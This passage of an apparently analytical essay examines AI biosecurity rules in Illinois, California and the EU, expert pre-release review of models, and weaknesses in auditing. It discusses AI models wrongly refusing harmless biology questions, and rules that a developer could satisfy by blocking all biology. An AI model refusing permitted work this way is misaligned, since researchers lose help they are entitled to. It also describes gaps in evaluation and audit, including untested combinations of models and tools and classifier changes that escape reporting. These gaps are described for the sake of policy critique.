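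Researchers who want to complain about a refusal fare even worse. Members of the public in Illinois will be able to report a "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but a wrongly blocked question does not count as one. Developers there must also publish a way for people to contact them, but the engrossed bill does not require them to reply. California's new reporting system is for misconduct by auditors. EU law lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about breaches of the AI Act, but a developer does not breach the Act simply by refusing to help a virologist.

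Lawmakers wrote these rules to prevent disasters, so a developer could satisfy all of them by blocking every question about biology. The ITPRB's audits have the same bias, since they check for dangerous projects that a PI called harmless but not for harmless projects that reviewers delayed.

A reasonable explanation for this is that regulation should concentrate on the mistake the market does not correct. Customers can complain or leave when a developer blocks their harmless requests, but nobody complains when a model helps the wrong person. Market pressure works less well for biologists, though, because they are such a small share of most developers' customers that a developer could lose all of them and still see its revenue grow.

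### One review for every user

Reviewing the model instead of each request gives experts time to deliberate. Suppose ten experts spend 12 weeks on a model before its release, or 4,800 hours. If the model then receives a million biology requests a day for six months, their work comes to about a tenth of a second per request. That is too little time to judge a request, but the experts do not need to, because what they learn about the model's abilities applies to every user.

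Reviewers would also have better options than a classifier does. They could recommend delaying the release, restricting a particular capability to vetted laboratories, or adding a safeguard and repeating the test. They could check the claims that current safeguards depend on, such as Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is too weak at long research tasks to need the broad block applied to Fable 5.

Still, the experts cannot know who will use the model or for what. Their findings about its skill with viruses would be the same whether the user was a university developing a vaccine or the military institute in the chikungunya case. They could decide that viral design is too risky for the general public, but someone would still have to decide which laboratories may use it and for which experiments.

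Testing one model at a time can also miss what several can do together. Pannu and colleagues warned that none of the small biosecurity studies published by then had examined combinations of language models, biological design tools and laboratory robots. A language model that cannot design a protein may be able to operate a specialized program that designs one. Two developers' products might each pass a fair evaluation, but a user with both could do something that neither set of evaluators tested.

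Evaluators and auditors depend on the developer for much of their evidence, as reviewers of a grant application depend on the PI, because the developer knows the model best and usually has the only complete records. In Illinois, the developer also writes the framework and chooses the auditor, and it must rehire or replace that auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. The ITPRB has no such relationship with the scientists whose projects it reviews, nor does the EU's AI Office with developers.

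Annual audits also lag behind changes to the systems they review. Fable 5 alone went through two model versions and two biology classifiers between June and September 2026, so an auditor the next summer would have to assess several systems, some of which no longer exist. Illinois also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Loosening a classifier could give strangers more help with virology than releasing a new model would, and it is unclear whether that change alone would require a report.
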